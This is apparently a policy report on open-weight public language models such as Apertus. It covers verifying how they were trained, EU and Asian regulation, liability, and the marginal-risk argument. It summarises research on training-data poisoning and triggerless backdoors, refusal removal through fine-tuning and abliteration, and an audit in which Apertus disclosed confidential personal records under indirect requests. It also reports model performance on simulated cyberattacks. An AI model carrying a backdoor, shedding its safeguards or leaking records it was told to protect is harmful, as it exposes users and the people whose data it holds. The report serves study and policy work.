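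| Pipeline | Knowledge of the filters, which helps poisoned text get past them | Code review, and a record of how the developer built the model |

Of everything a developer can publish about a model, the weights matter most for safety. Attacks that use them are often more effective than attacks through prompts alone, and some also work on other models, including closed ones. But much of what researchers know about protecting closed models comes from experiments on open ones. Zingg and colleagues still think open weights favour attackers, because a developer can't quickly repair a model or recall the copies people already have.

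Open data is of limited help against poisoning. Research cited in the paper suggests that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. The same few documents are harder to find in a larger dataset. Tools that examine the weights can detect some poisoned models, but they often fail when the bad behaviour needs no trigger.

The published code is closest to ordinary software, so the old argument for openness mostly holds for it. Reviewers can find a malicious script, or a program that feeds the model its data in an order chosen to manipulate it. Developers could also limit their own control over the data by publishing a hash of the whole collection, then using a public source of random numbers to select the documents and their order. A dishonest developer would then have to plant more poisoned documents to be sure that some got in, which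 might make them easier to find.

The paper reviews other people's research and calls for measurements of how much risk each part adds, but doesn't make them itself. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to treat the decision to publish weights as the main safety decision. An attacker who has the weights already has most of the advantages, and publishing the data and code probably adds much less.

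### What outsiders can check today

Comparing file hashes catches a poisoned copy on a fake website, but not a fault that was there from the start.

Many people also run compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model fits on a smaller computer. These have different hashes from the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a compressed copy verifiable only if an outsider can reproduce the exact file from what its publisher has disclosed. This requires the original weights, any text used to tune the compression, and details of the software. If the publisher keeps any of these secret, a signature on the file shows who released it but not whether it was made from, say, Apertus.

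Outsiders can search open training data for questions from common benchmarks, which users of a closed model can't do. A model trained on those questions may score well without being very capable.

The most demanding check available now is partial retraining. An outsider starts from a checkpoint saved during training, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint, and sees whether the results are close. This would probably expose a developer who had secretly trained on a huge collection of books, but it could miss a few poisoned documents, because they might change the weights no more than the normal variation between two runs on the same data.

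### Why training doesn't give the same result twice

The variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits of every number rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 again gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences carry over and can grow.

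*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can avoid this. The researchers, who work at the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They forced every chip to add numbers in the same order and fixed the order of the training data, so anyone can repeat a step of pretraining on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit by bit. They count Apertus and OLMo among the models that lack this property, which contradicts the launch claim of "full reproducibility".

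No single volunteer could repeat all 80,957 steps of the run, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. If a developer had tampered with k steps, the probability that m random checks would all miss it is about (1 − k/80,957)ᵐ. With 1,000 checks, auditors would have a 71 percent chance of catching tampering that affected 100 steps, but only about a 1 percent chance if it affected a single step. They would need to check nearly every step to rule out a small change.

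The method is also slow, running at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary training software on the same six machines. The company therefore trained on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for a similar model, and its model does worse on benchmarks. The audit also relies on Gensyn's own proprietary library.

### Cheaper proofs and their limits

Other methods provide less certainty or require users to trust someone else. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps checkpoints and records of the data, and a checker repeats selected parts of the training. Because of the rounding differences, the checker has to accept results that are close but not identical. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile because researchers have found ways to defeat it.

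Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it followed a procedure without revealing the data, but they still require far too much computation to be practical. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that one recent system takes up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. The larger Apertus model has 7,000 times as many weights.

Liu and Sharma propose a method that requires less computation. After each training step, their software adds a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data to a signed record. It repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they match the record. A developer could use the record to prove that a particular document was in the training data or, if the training is open, that it wasn't. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

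The practical version works only if the developer can't copy or alter the small program that signs the record. The researchers disguised the program's code to make this difficult, but they haven't proved it impossible. A government worried about a determined foreign state might want stronger protection.

Attested training lets users check how a model was trained by trusting a chip maker instead of the developer. The training code runs in a sealed part of the chip, which signs a report on the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users can rely on the report as long as the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken into the sealed part. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. It is also awkward for a sovereign model, because the manufacturer would probably be a foreign company such as Nvidia.

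The extra computing time would matter to a university. If the measured overheads stayed the same for a model as large as the bigger Apertus, Gensyn's method would raise pretraining from 6 million GPU hours to roughly 30 million, and Liu and Sharma's method would raise it to about 7 million. A project that already has a national supercomputer could handle the smaller increase, although nobody has tried either method on such a large model.

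Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the published data to train the model. The proof would still hold if that data contained a backdoor and the model learned it. It would also hold if the data included text written by another model, which can pass on some of that other model's tendencies.

### What researchers have found in open data

Open data has already led to discoveries that nobody could have made about a secret collection. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measures how much state media is in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, the web collections from which Apertus takes much of its text. The researchers matched the pages against a database of news outlets that governments own or strongly influence, and found 118 million matching articles in 114 languages.

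Some state-owned broadcasters have independent editors. But among the state-media pages in the English collection, the share from outlets whose editorial line the state controls rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Government messaging may therefore partly shape a model's answers about a war or an election, even if the model's developers are neutral.

The figures describe FineWeb before the Apertus team applied its own filters, none of which targets propaganda. The team also removed pages from sites that block AI crawlers, which could raise the state-controlled share further if independent broadcasters block crawlers more often than state-controlled ones do. This is only a hypothesis, but anyone could test it with the published data.

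Some governments or their supporters may already be writing text for language models to train on. In 2024, a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian messages across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how Tilde filters Russian state propaganda out of its training data. Tilde also removes Russian-language text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on them. This is a political judgment as well as a safety measure, and users can dispute it only because Tilde has explained it.

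Researchers can also run experiments with open data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added a small amount of artificial poisoned text to the early stages of Apertus's pretraining and published that text. Others can now study whether the effects survive trillions of tokens of later training. They can also look for traces in version 1.5, since it continues from the same weights.

### Tracing a fault to a stage of training

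*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), an audit of Apertus 1.5, shows both the benefits and the limits of openness. Otroshi Shahreza, who works at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and wasn't part of the Apertus team, tested whether the model could keep other people's data confidential. In his tests, the model played an assistant at a hospital, tax office or similar service. It received three invented personal records and an instruction to disclose each one only to the person it described.

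When a user openly asked for someone else's data, the smaller model disclosed it 26 percent of the time and the larger one 4 percent. A certain kind of indirect request worked far more often. Because the weights from each training stage are public, the audit could show when this weakness grew:

| After this stage | Disclosure by the smaller model | Disclosure by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 84% |
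| Reinforcement learning | 82% | 96% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 97% | 95% |
| Charter training | 96% | not used |

The weakness was already there after the first stage, and reinforcement learning made it worse in both models. This may be partly because the reinforcement learning stage used 349,300 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and code, but none on safety. The last stage, based on the Swiss charter, hardly changed the result. An outsider with only the finished weights could have found the weakness, but not which stage made it worse.

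Openness didn't prevent the fault. The fully open Olmo 3 7B disclosed the records in response to 76 percent of the same indirect requests, while Google's Gemma 4 models, whose training data is secret, did so for at most 1 percent. Careful training for this situation seems to matter more than how much the developers published.

The tests used 90 invented scenarios, and another language model wrote the requests, so the percentages don't predict how often real services leak data. The audit also left out protections that a host could add around the model. Even so, a hospital should control which records the model receives instead of relying on an instruction to keep them secret. Otroshi Shahreza sent the results to the Apertus team before publishing them, so the developers can now look for a remedy at the right stage.

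### Which benefits require full openness?

A government needs only open weights to be independent of a supplier, so Meta's Llama protects it from a sudden cut-off as well as Apertus does. Open weights also let several companies offer the same model, which tends to lower the price. Open data and code matter when the government wants to find the cause of a fault or train a successor.

Regulators can use published training data to check whether a developer removed hazardous text or respected opt-outs. A company can also allow these checks by showing its data to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but then only the auditor decides what to look for. Because FineWeb is public, researchers could study the state media in it without anyone's permission.

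An official seal of approval could mislead people, because the auditor may have inspected data that the developer never used to train the model, and for a large model has no practical way to rule this out. A regulator that approves a model should therefore say that it checked the published data and code, and state separately what it could establish about the weights.

Zingg and colleagues recommend choosing the level of openness case by case. They suggest that publishing only the weights may be best for users who want to host and adapt a model themselves. For people with little technical knowledge, they think a closed model may be better, because these users can't inspect an open model and may be harmed by attacks that openness makes easier.

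Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper yet. Its advice on less technical users is open to doubt, because they can benefit from other people's inspections. If a hospital reads the Idiap audit and changes its system, patients can be better off even if they don't understand training stages. This works only if someone pays for such audits and deployers act on them, and publishing the files doesn't guarantee either.

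## Who is answerable once the weights are public?

No single organisation answers for a public model after release. The hosts and deployers that run it can notice a fault and switch it off, while the developer can only offer a better version. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model like Apertus to respect copyright and describe the training data, but not to look for dangerous abilities or repair safety faults.

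### From the funder to the user

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Oleg Lavrovsky, its community lead, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 modified versions. Although one user can download a model many times, the developers probably don't know who runs most of the copies.

| Party | What it controls | What it can log | What it can correct or withdraw |
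|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Confederation (funder) | Money and public computing time | Nothing about individual use | Funding for the next version |
| Swiss AI (developer) | Training and the official download page | Email addresses and usernames from that page | The official files, but not other people's copies |
| Swisscom, Public AI (hosts) | Model version, guardrails and accounts | Prompts and answers | The service, for all its users at once |
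| Artificialy (fine-tuner for Ticino) | Translation data and the tuned model | Test results and the canton's feedback | The tuned model, by retraining it |
| MeditronFO team (public fine-tuner) | Medical training data | Downloads | Its own files, but not other people's copies |
| Ticino, Bajour (deployers) | Who uses the model, and for what | Prompts, documents and answers | The tool, a translation or an article |
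| User or person affected | Whether to rely on an answer, if they know a model wrote it | Their own copy of the answer | Nothing directly, but they can complain or sue |

Swisscom (2025) offers Apertus to organisations that don't want to run it themselves. The Confederation funds the model and also owns a majority of Swisscom, so it controls one of the companies that provide it. Schlag lists Amazon, Microsoft, Exoscale and Infomaniak among the other hosts. Each host decides when to change versions and which guardrails to use, so a fault that Swisscom fixes in an afternoon could remain on another service for months.

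The canton of Ticino's computing centre runs a translation model on its own chips, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Artificialy made the model by fine-tuning the smaller Apertus, using human translations and feedback in the final stage. About 100 cantonal employees were to test it first. In Artificialy's benchmark, the model scored 90 percent before fine-tuning and 94 percent afterwards, while the larger Apertus scored 92 percent without fine-tuning.

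Employees could already use online services such as DeepL, but they had to remove personal details from sensitive documents by hand. The canton can now keep those documents on its own machines, although it still needs Artificialy to retrain the model. The migration office benefits most, and an error there could harm an applicant who doesn't know that a model translated their papers. An average score of 94 percent doesn't measure how often that would happen.

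Deployers can also misunderstand what they are using. Rudi Belotti of the computing centre described the training data as "not proprietary or copyright-protected but released for AI training". The developers promise less. Much of the data comes from ordinary web pages whose owners hadn't blocked AI crawlers, and copyright still covers many of those pages.

Bajour runs Apertus locally too. EPFL reports that Bajour's journalists use a search tool to trace politicians' positions through years of cantonal parliament transcripts and find inconsistencies in them. If the tool reports a contradiction that does not exist and Bajour prints it, the politician will hold the newsroom responsible. Its editors can at least check the answer against the transcript before publication. Bajour also offers its tools to other newsrooms, so it would need to warn them about any fault it found.

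Researchers at EPFL made MeditronFO by adapting five fully open models for medicine, including both sizes of Apertus. According to *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), the data used for this adaptation is open too, so researchers can look for the source of an error in both the original training data and the added medical data.

Publishing a medical model is different from selling a medical device. Under EU and Swiss device rules, whoever markets software for diagnosis or treatment is its manufacturer and has to show that it is safe. A company that turns MeditronFO into a product would take on this duty. If a doctor downloads the weights and asks the model about a patient, no manufacturer has checked it for that use.

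### Who would act on a fault?

If someone discovered that the smaller Apertus model often drops the word "not" when it translates from Serbian, Swiss AI could publish corrected weights and Swisscom could install them. Ticino would have to wait until Artificialy had repeated its fine-tuning and tests. Each public derivative would need its own repair, and some developers may no longer maintain theirs.

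It can also be hard to tell who is at fault for a wrong answer. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions about the city, and got a wrong population figure. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Ibrahim that the model was only part of the problem, because the search system hadn't picked the most recent source. Swiss AI couldn't have worked this out from the answer alone.

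Deployers should record the model version, the question, the documents the system retrieved, and the answer. These logs would often contain personal data, so a migration office would also have to restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period.

Switzerland has no general AI law that would let an authority order Swiss AI to repair a safety fault. The federal data protection commissioner can order federal bodies and private organisations to change or stop their processing of personal data, but this power covers only some privacy faults, not problems such as bad health advice. In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026.

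### What the EU requires of a developer

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if it generates language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, to train. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

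A public authority can be a provider even if it gives the model away. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, although the Commission decides case by case. This could make Charles University responsible for OpenEuroLLM's models, even though the other partners do much of the work.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
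| Give information to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Have a copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Assess and reduce risks, test against attacks, report serious incidents, secure the model | no | no | yes |

The Act classes the most advanced models as having systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the provider of such a model from any of the Act's duties.

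Developers of other open-source models are exempt from documentation duties because open weights already provide some transparency. They still have duties on copyright and training data, because they can publish weights without revealing either. Apertus goes well beyond these two duties, which are in Article 53. In his April talk, Schlag marks Apertus as compliant with that article and OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek as noncompliant. This is his own assessment, and compliance doesn't involve any safety tests for an open-source model.

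OpenAI and Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission treats as a straightforward way to show compliance. The Swiss National AI Institute states that it hasn't signed. It can show compliance by other means, but the Commission warns that it may send more questions to developers that haven't signed.

Apertus may not qualify for the open-source exemptions. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions and identity checks, but it treats requiring personal data for access like charging money, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. If Swiss AI used the email addresses from its download form to contact possible industry partners, for example, it could lose the exemptions. It already publishes most of the documentation it would then have to provide, but it would also need an EU representative. The institute names none in its July 2026 summary, which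 suggests it is relying on the exemption.

### How the Act reaches Switzerland

A developer outside the EU is still the provider if it makes its model available there, and uploading weights that Europeans can download is enough. The developer remains the provider even if another company, such as Hugging Face, stores the files. If Swiss AI had clearly excluded the EU, a company that then built Apertus into a European product would have become the provider instead.

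The Swiss institute seems to accept that the Act applies to Apertus, since it filed the training summary and recorded 14 July 2026 as the date it placed version 1.5 on the EU market. A university could argue that the Act doesn't apply to a free research release, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guidelines offer some support for this, since they describe models that academic groups train only for research as not representative of those the Act targets. The argument is weaker for Apertus, because its developers allow commercial use and promote it to companies.

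The duties began on 2 August 2025, a month before the first Apertus came out. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How much computing counts as a systemic risk?

The Commission suggests this formula for large models that use all their weights for every token:

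C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each training token, a model needs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how the weight should change. The first large Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63 percent of the threshold of 10²⁵.

The table applies the formula to several models. Solar Open 2 uses only some of its weights at a time, so P includes only those weights.

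| Model | P | D | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10²³ | 9% |
| LLM-jp-4, 8.6B | 8.6 billion | 12 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4% |

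All of these count as general-purpose models, but none reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The larger Apertus is closest because the Commission adds up all the training a developer gives the same model, including the extra training for version 1.5. With 70 billion weights, it would reach the threshold after training on about 23.8 trillion tokens, 6.8 trillion more than it has so far. It could get there slightly earlier because post-training and the computing used to generate non-public training text also count.

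Training compute is easy to measure, but it's only a rough guide to a model's danger. By this formula, Solar Open 2 took about an eighth as much as the larger Apertus 1.5, although Upstage built it to compete with much stronger models. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission also planned to review the threshold this year.

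### When does a fine-tuner become responsible?

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the number of weights stays the same, it cancels out:

(6 × P × D₂) / (6 × P × D₁) = D₂ / D₁

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the modification. For the first large Apertus, the limit is 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 0.07 percent of the original compute. A company could do this almost 500 times before reaching the limit.

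Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less training than building the model. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their longest fine-tuning attacks, equal to 0.002 percent of the tokens used to train the larger Apertus model. Abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal, needs no further training.

Even a major upgrade can stay under the limit. The extra training for version 1.5 came to 13 percent of the original amount for the larger Apertus model and 27 percent for the smaller one. Another company that had done this training and added image and sound input wouldn't normally have become a provider.

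The limit can also be lower when a model's developer doesn't disclose its training compute. If a modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²³ operations. For a 70-billion-weight model below the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 79 billion tokens, one sixty-third of the limit for Apertus.

A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". This makes sense for Artificialy, which would otherwise have to act as a model provider because it improved a translation tool. But adding or removing refusals takes very little computing, so the rule does not cover some of the changes that matter most for safety.

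The guidelines leave some room to act against these changes. The criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third limit is only an indicator of that. The Commission could argue that removing refusals meets this criterion, but the argument is weaker for a model that it doesn't consider a systemic risk.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would achieve little. A new provider's duties cover only its own modification, and an open-source release is exempt from the documentation duties. Someone who published an uncensored Apertus could comply with the Act by having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the fine-tuning data that accurately described the harmful examples.

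A rule based on what a modification does would work better than one based only on its size. For example, it could require anyone who publicly distributes a model after deliberately removing its safety training to label the model clearly and assess the risks. Anonymous uploaders would probably ignore this, but Hugging Face and commercial hosts could enforce it. Researchers who need such models for testing would need an exemption, or the rule would create extra work for people trying to make models safer.

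The EU has already adopted one ban based on what a system does. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies no matter how much computing went into building the system, but it hardly affects Apertus, which generates only text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Cooley confirms that the amendment didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began on 2 August. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand information and evaluate models. The Commission can order changes or a recall, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

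The EU AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The office is unlikely to make Swiss universities with a mid-sized model its next priority, and the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions.

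Outsiders can complain to the AI Office. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business daily Yicai, describes separate channels for the public, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers. A European company building on Apertus could use the second channel if it thought the model's copyright policy was inadequate. It would not have similar grounds to complain that the model is easy to jailbreak, because the Act doesn't require models below the systemic-risk threshold to resist attacks.

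A recall would also work poorly for open weights. In September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). OpenAI could comply with a recall by closing its European service. Swiss AI could remove the official files, and large hosts would probably do the same, but copies on private computers would keep working.

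Open models also divide supervision between regulators. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model. It can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it. If a French company builds a chatbot on Apertus, the AI Office supervises the model and French authorities supervise the chatbot. Gao reports that only eight member states had named their contact points for market supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

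### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers organisations that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and label its output. For "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending, companies must also manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight.

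The law also imposes safety duties on systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The models in the national contest are probably far below this. The Commission's second formula estimates training operations by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed used. SK Telecom planned to use 512 chips for about 70 days. Assuming a maximum of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 percent use, the formula gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the Korean threshold.

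South Korea's law doesn't require its national champions to do the safety work it expects for the largest models. The science ministry could still make that work a condition of receiving public chips. This would probably have more effect than the law's fines, which are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

Japan relies mainly on cooperation. Under its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act has no fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give guidance. Separate voluntary guidelines divide responsibilities among developers, companies that provide AI services and businesses that use them.

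This suits LLM-jp, since a research consortium can publish a model without hiring lawyers to check computing thresholds. It is less helpful to someone harmed by a service built on LLM-jp-4, who would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence, privacy or consumer protection.

### Who pays for the damage?

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

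The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the universities behind Apertus. A company that builds Apertus into a commercial product can be liable for the whole product, including faults in the model. This puts the cost on the party that earns money from the model and can test it for a particular use. But a small company could have to pay for a pretraining fault that it had no practical way to find.

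The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It wouldn't normally help someone who lost a residence permit because of a bad translation. It also doesn't apply in Switzerland, which has its own product liability law from 1993. Lawyers there still disagree about whether software is a product.

Under Ticino's public liability law, the canton must compensate people for damage its employees unlawfully cause in their official work, even if no employee was personally at fault. An applicant harmed by a translation could therefore claim against the canton without first proving whether the mistake came from Apertus, Artificialy or the employee who used the tool. The applicant would still have to show that the canton acted unlawfully and that this caused the damage.

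The liability of the universities and the Confederation is less clear. Federal law has a similar rule for organisations that carry out federal tasks, but no court seems to have decided whether publishing a language model is such a task. Public funding doesn't add to a developer's duties under the AI Act.

Public bodies have some extra duties when they use AI. From December 2027, EU authorities will have to register their high-risk systems and, for most of them, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them. Migration is one of the high-risk areas, but the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may fall outside the rules. A tool like Ticino's would therefore probably not be covered, even in an EU country.

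Some purchasing rules can influence a supplier even when its model falls below every computing threshold. South Korean public bodies must give priority to high-impact AI products that have undergone an impact assessment. In Japan, Digital Agency guidelines require each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and check the risks of generative AI before buying it.

A public body can also write the missing duties into its contracts. Ticino could require Artificialy to name the exact version of Apertus, follow the developers' fault reports, and test and install a corrected version within a set number of days. The contract could also say who pays for any retraining and who may switch the tool off in the meantime. Swiss AI could help by running a mailing list about safety faults, open to anyone, including people who got their copy elsewhere.

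## Would the same choices hold for a stronger public model?

The same choices probably wouldn't hold for a stronger public model. Today's public developers can justify fairly light testing because anyone who wants to cause harm can already download something more capable. This justification would be much weaker for a public model that matched the best open-weight models. South Korea plans to start building such a model in March 2027, but it hasn't announced whether it will publish the weights or what safety tests the model must pass.

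### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible, depends on what attackers can already use. Suppose an attacker succeeds at some task with probability e using the best tool already available, and with probability n using the new model. The attacker will choose the better of the two, so the release raises the chance of success by

max(0, n − e)

Suppose existing models succeed at 30 percent of a set of harmful tasks. Releasing a new model that succeeds at 10 percent adds nothing, even if the model is somewhat dangerous in itself, whereas one that succeeds at 45 percent adds 15 percentage points. The Apertus team used this reasoning when outside testers found version 1.5 somewhat useful for cyberattacks.

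The answer depends on which existing models the new one is compared with. A closed model raises e only as far as attackers can use it, because its host can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban people. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, has a looser standard. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this would let it publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one, giving attackers the same abilities without the host's safeguards. Public developers should therefore compare their models mainly with what people can already download.

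To justify light testing, a developer also has to assume that its model will stay less capable than the best downloadable models, even after fine-tuning, and that it adds no new danger in languages with few speakers.

### Will public models stay behind?

The academic consortia are far behind. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model. It is harder to determine how fast the best open models are improving, which matters because they set the baseline that a stronger public model would have to meet.

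The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines AISI's April results with a July assessment by a joint team from AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
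|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models in July | closed | – | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

An open-weight model completed the whole attack on the simulated network about three months after the first closed model did, though much less reliably. The network was weakly defended and had a deliberately planted way in. The gap was wider on a test of writing working exploits for the Chrome browser's V8 engine, where Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

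In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is shortest on narrow tasks and longest on full attacks, although AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

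General benchmarks can hide this difference. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in cybersecurity. Two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, showed a larger lag in long simulated attacks, which suggests to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. A government therefore can't estimate a model's marginal risk from its place in a general ranking and needs to test the dangerous abilities directly.

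The baseline could stop rising, although it can't fall because people keep their copies of Kimi K3. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, but it still scored higher than its predecessor. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or help find vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether the final rules will cover the weights of general models.

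If Chinese companies hold back their models and a public project doesn't, the public model could become the most dangerous one anyone can download, even if its developer doesn't change its plans.

### Small languages and fine-tuning

A model that is weak overall can still be the best tool in one language. Apertus 1.5, for example, translates into Romansh much better than its predecessor. For a propagandist writing in Romansh, n may already be higher than e.

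The extra harm is probably modest, because nearly all Romansh speakers also read German and a propagandist can already reach them with other models. This argument is weaker for a language whose speakers share no second language and for which a public model is clearly the best available. Developers of such a model should test it for persuasion and fraud in that language, since they can learn little from comparisons based on English.

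South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thinks the country's existing models could find a wide range of software flaws if they were fine-tuned on security data and vulnerability scenarios (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). If he is right, an attacker with the same weights and similar data could do this too.

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss suggest the opposite, because the model performed worse than the closed o3 even after hostile fine-tuning. But marginal risk depends on the alternatives an attacker has now, not those available in 2025. Anyone who can fine-tune Apertus can also fine-tune another open model, which removes much of the advantage of using Apertus.

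A small group may be able to afford fine-tuning for a model with 8 billion weights but not for one with 2.8 trillion, so the smaller Apertus should be compared with other small models, such as Alibaba's Qwen series. As long as those are at least as good a starting point, fine-tuning doesn't undermine the marginal-risk argument for Apertus, but it would undermine the same argument for a public model that was the best of its size.

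### The 2026 export controls

Governments have reasons to want stronger models anyway, and the United States gave them another on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

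Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

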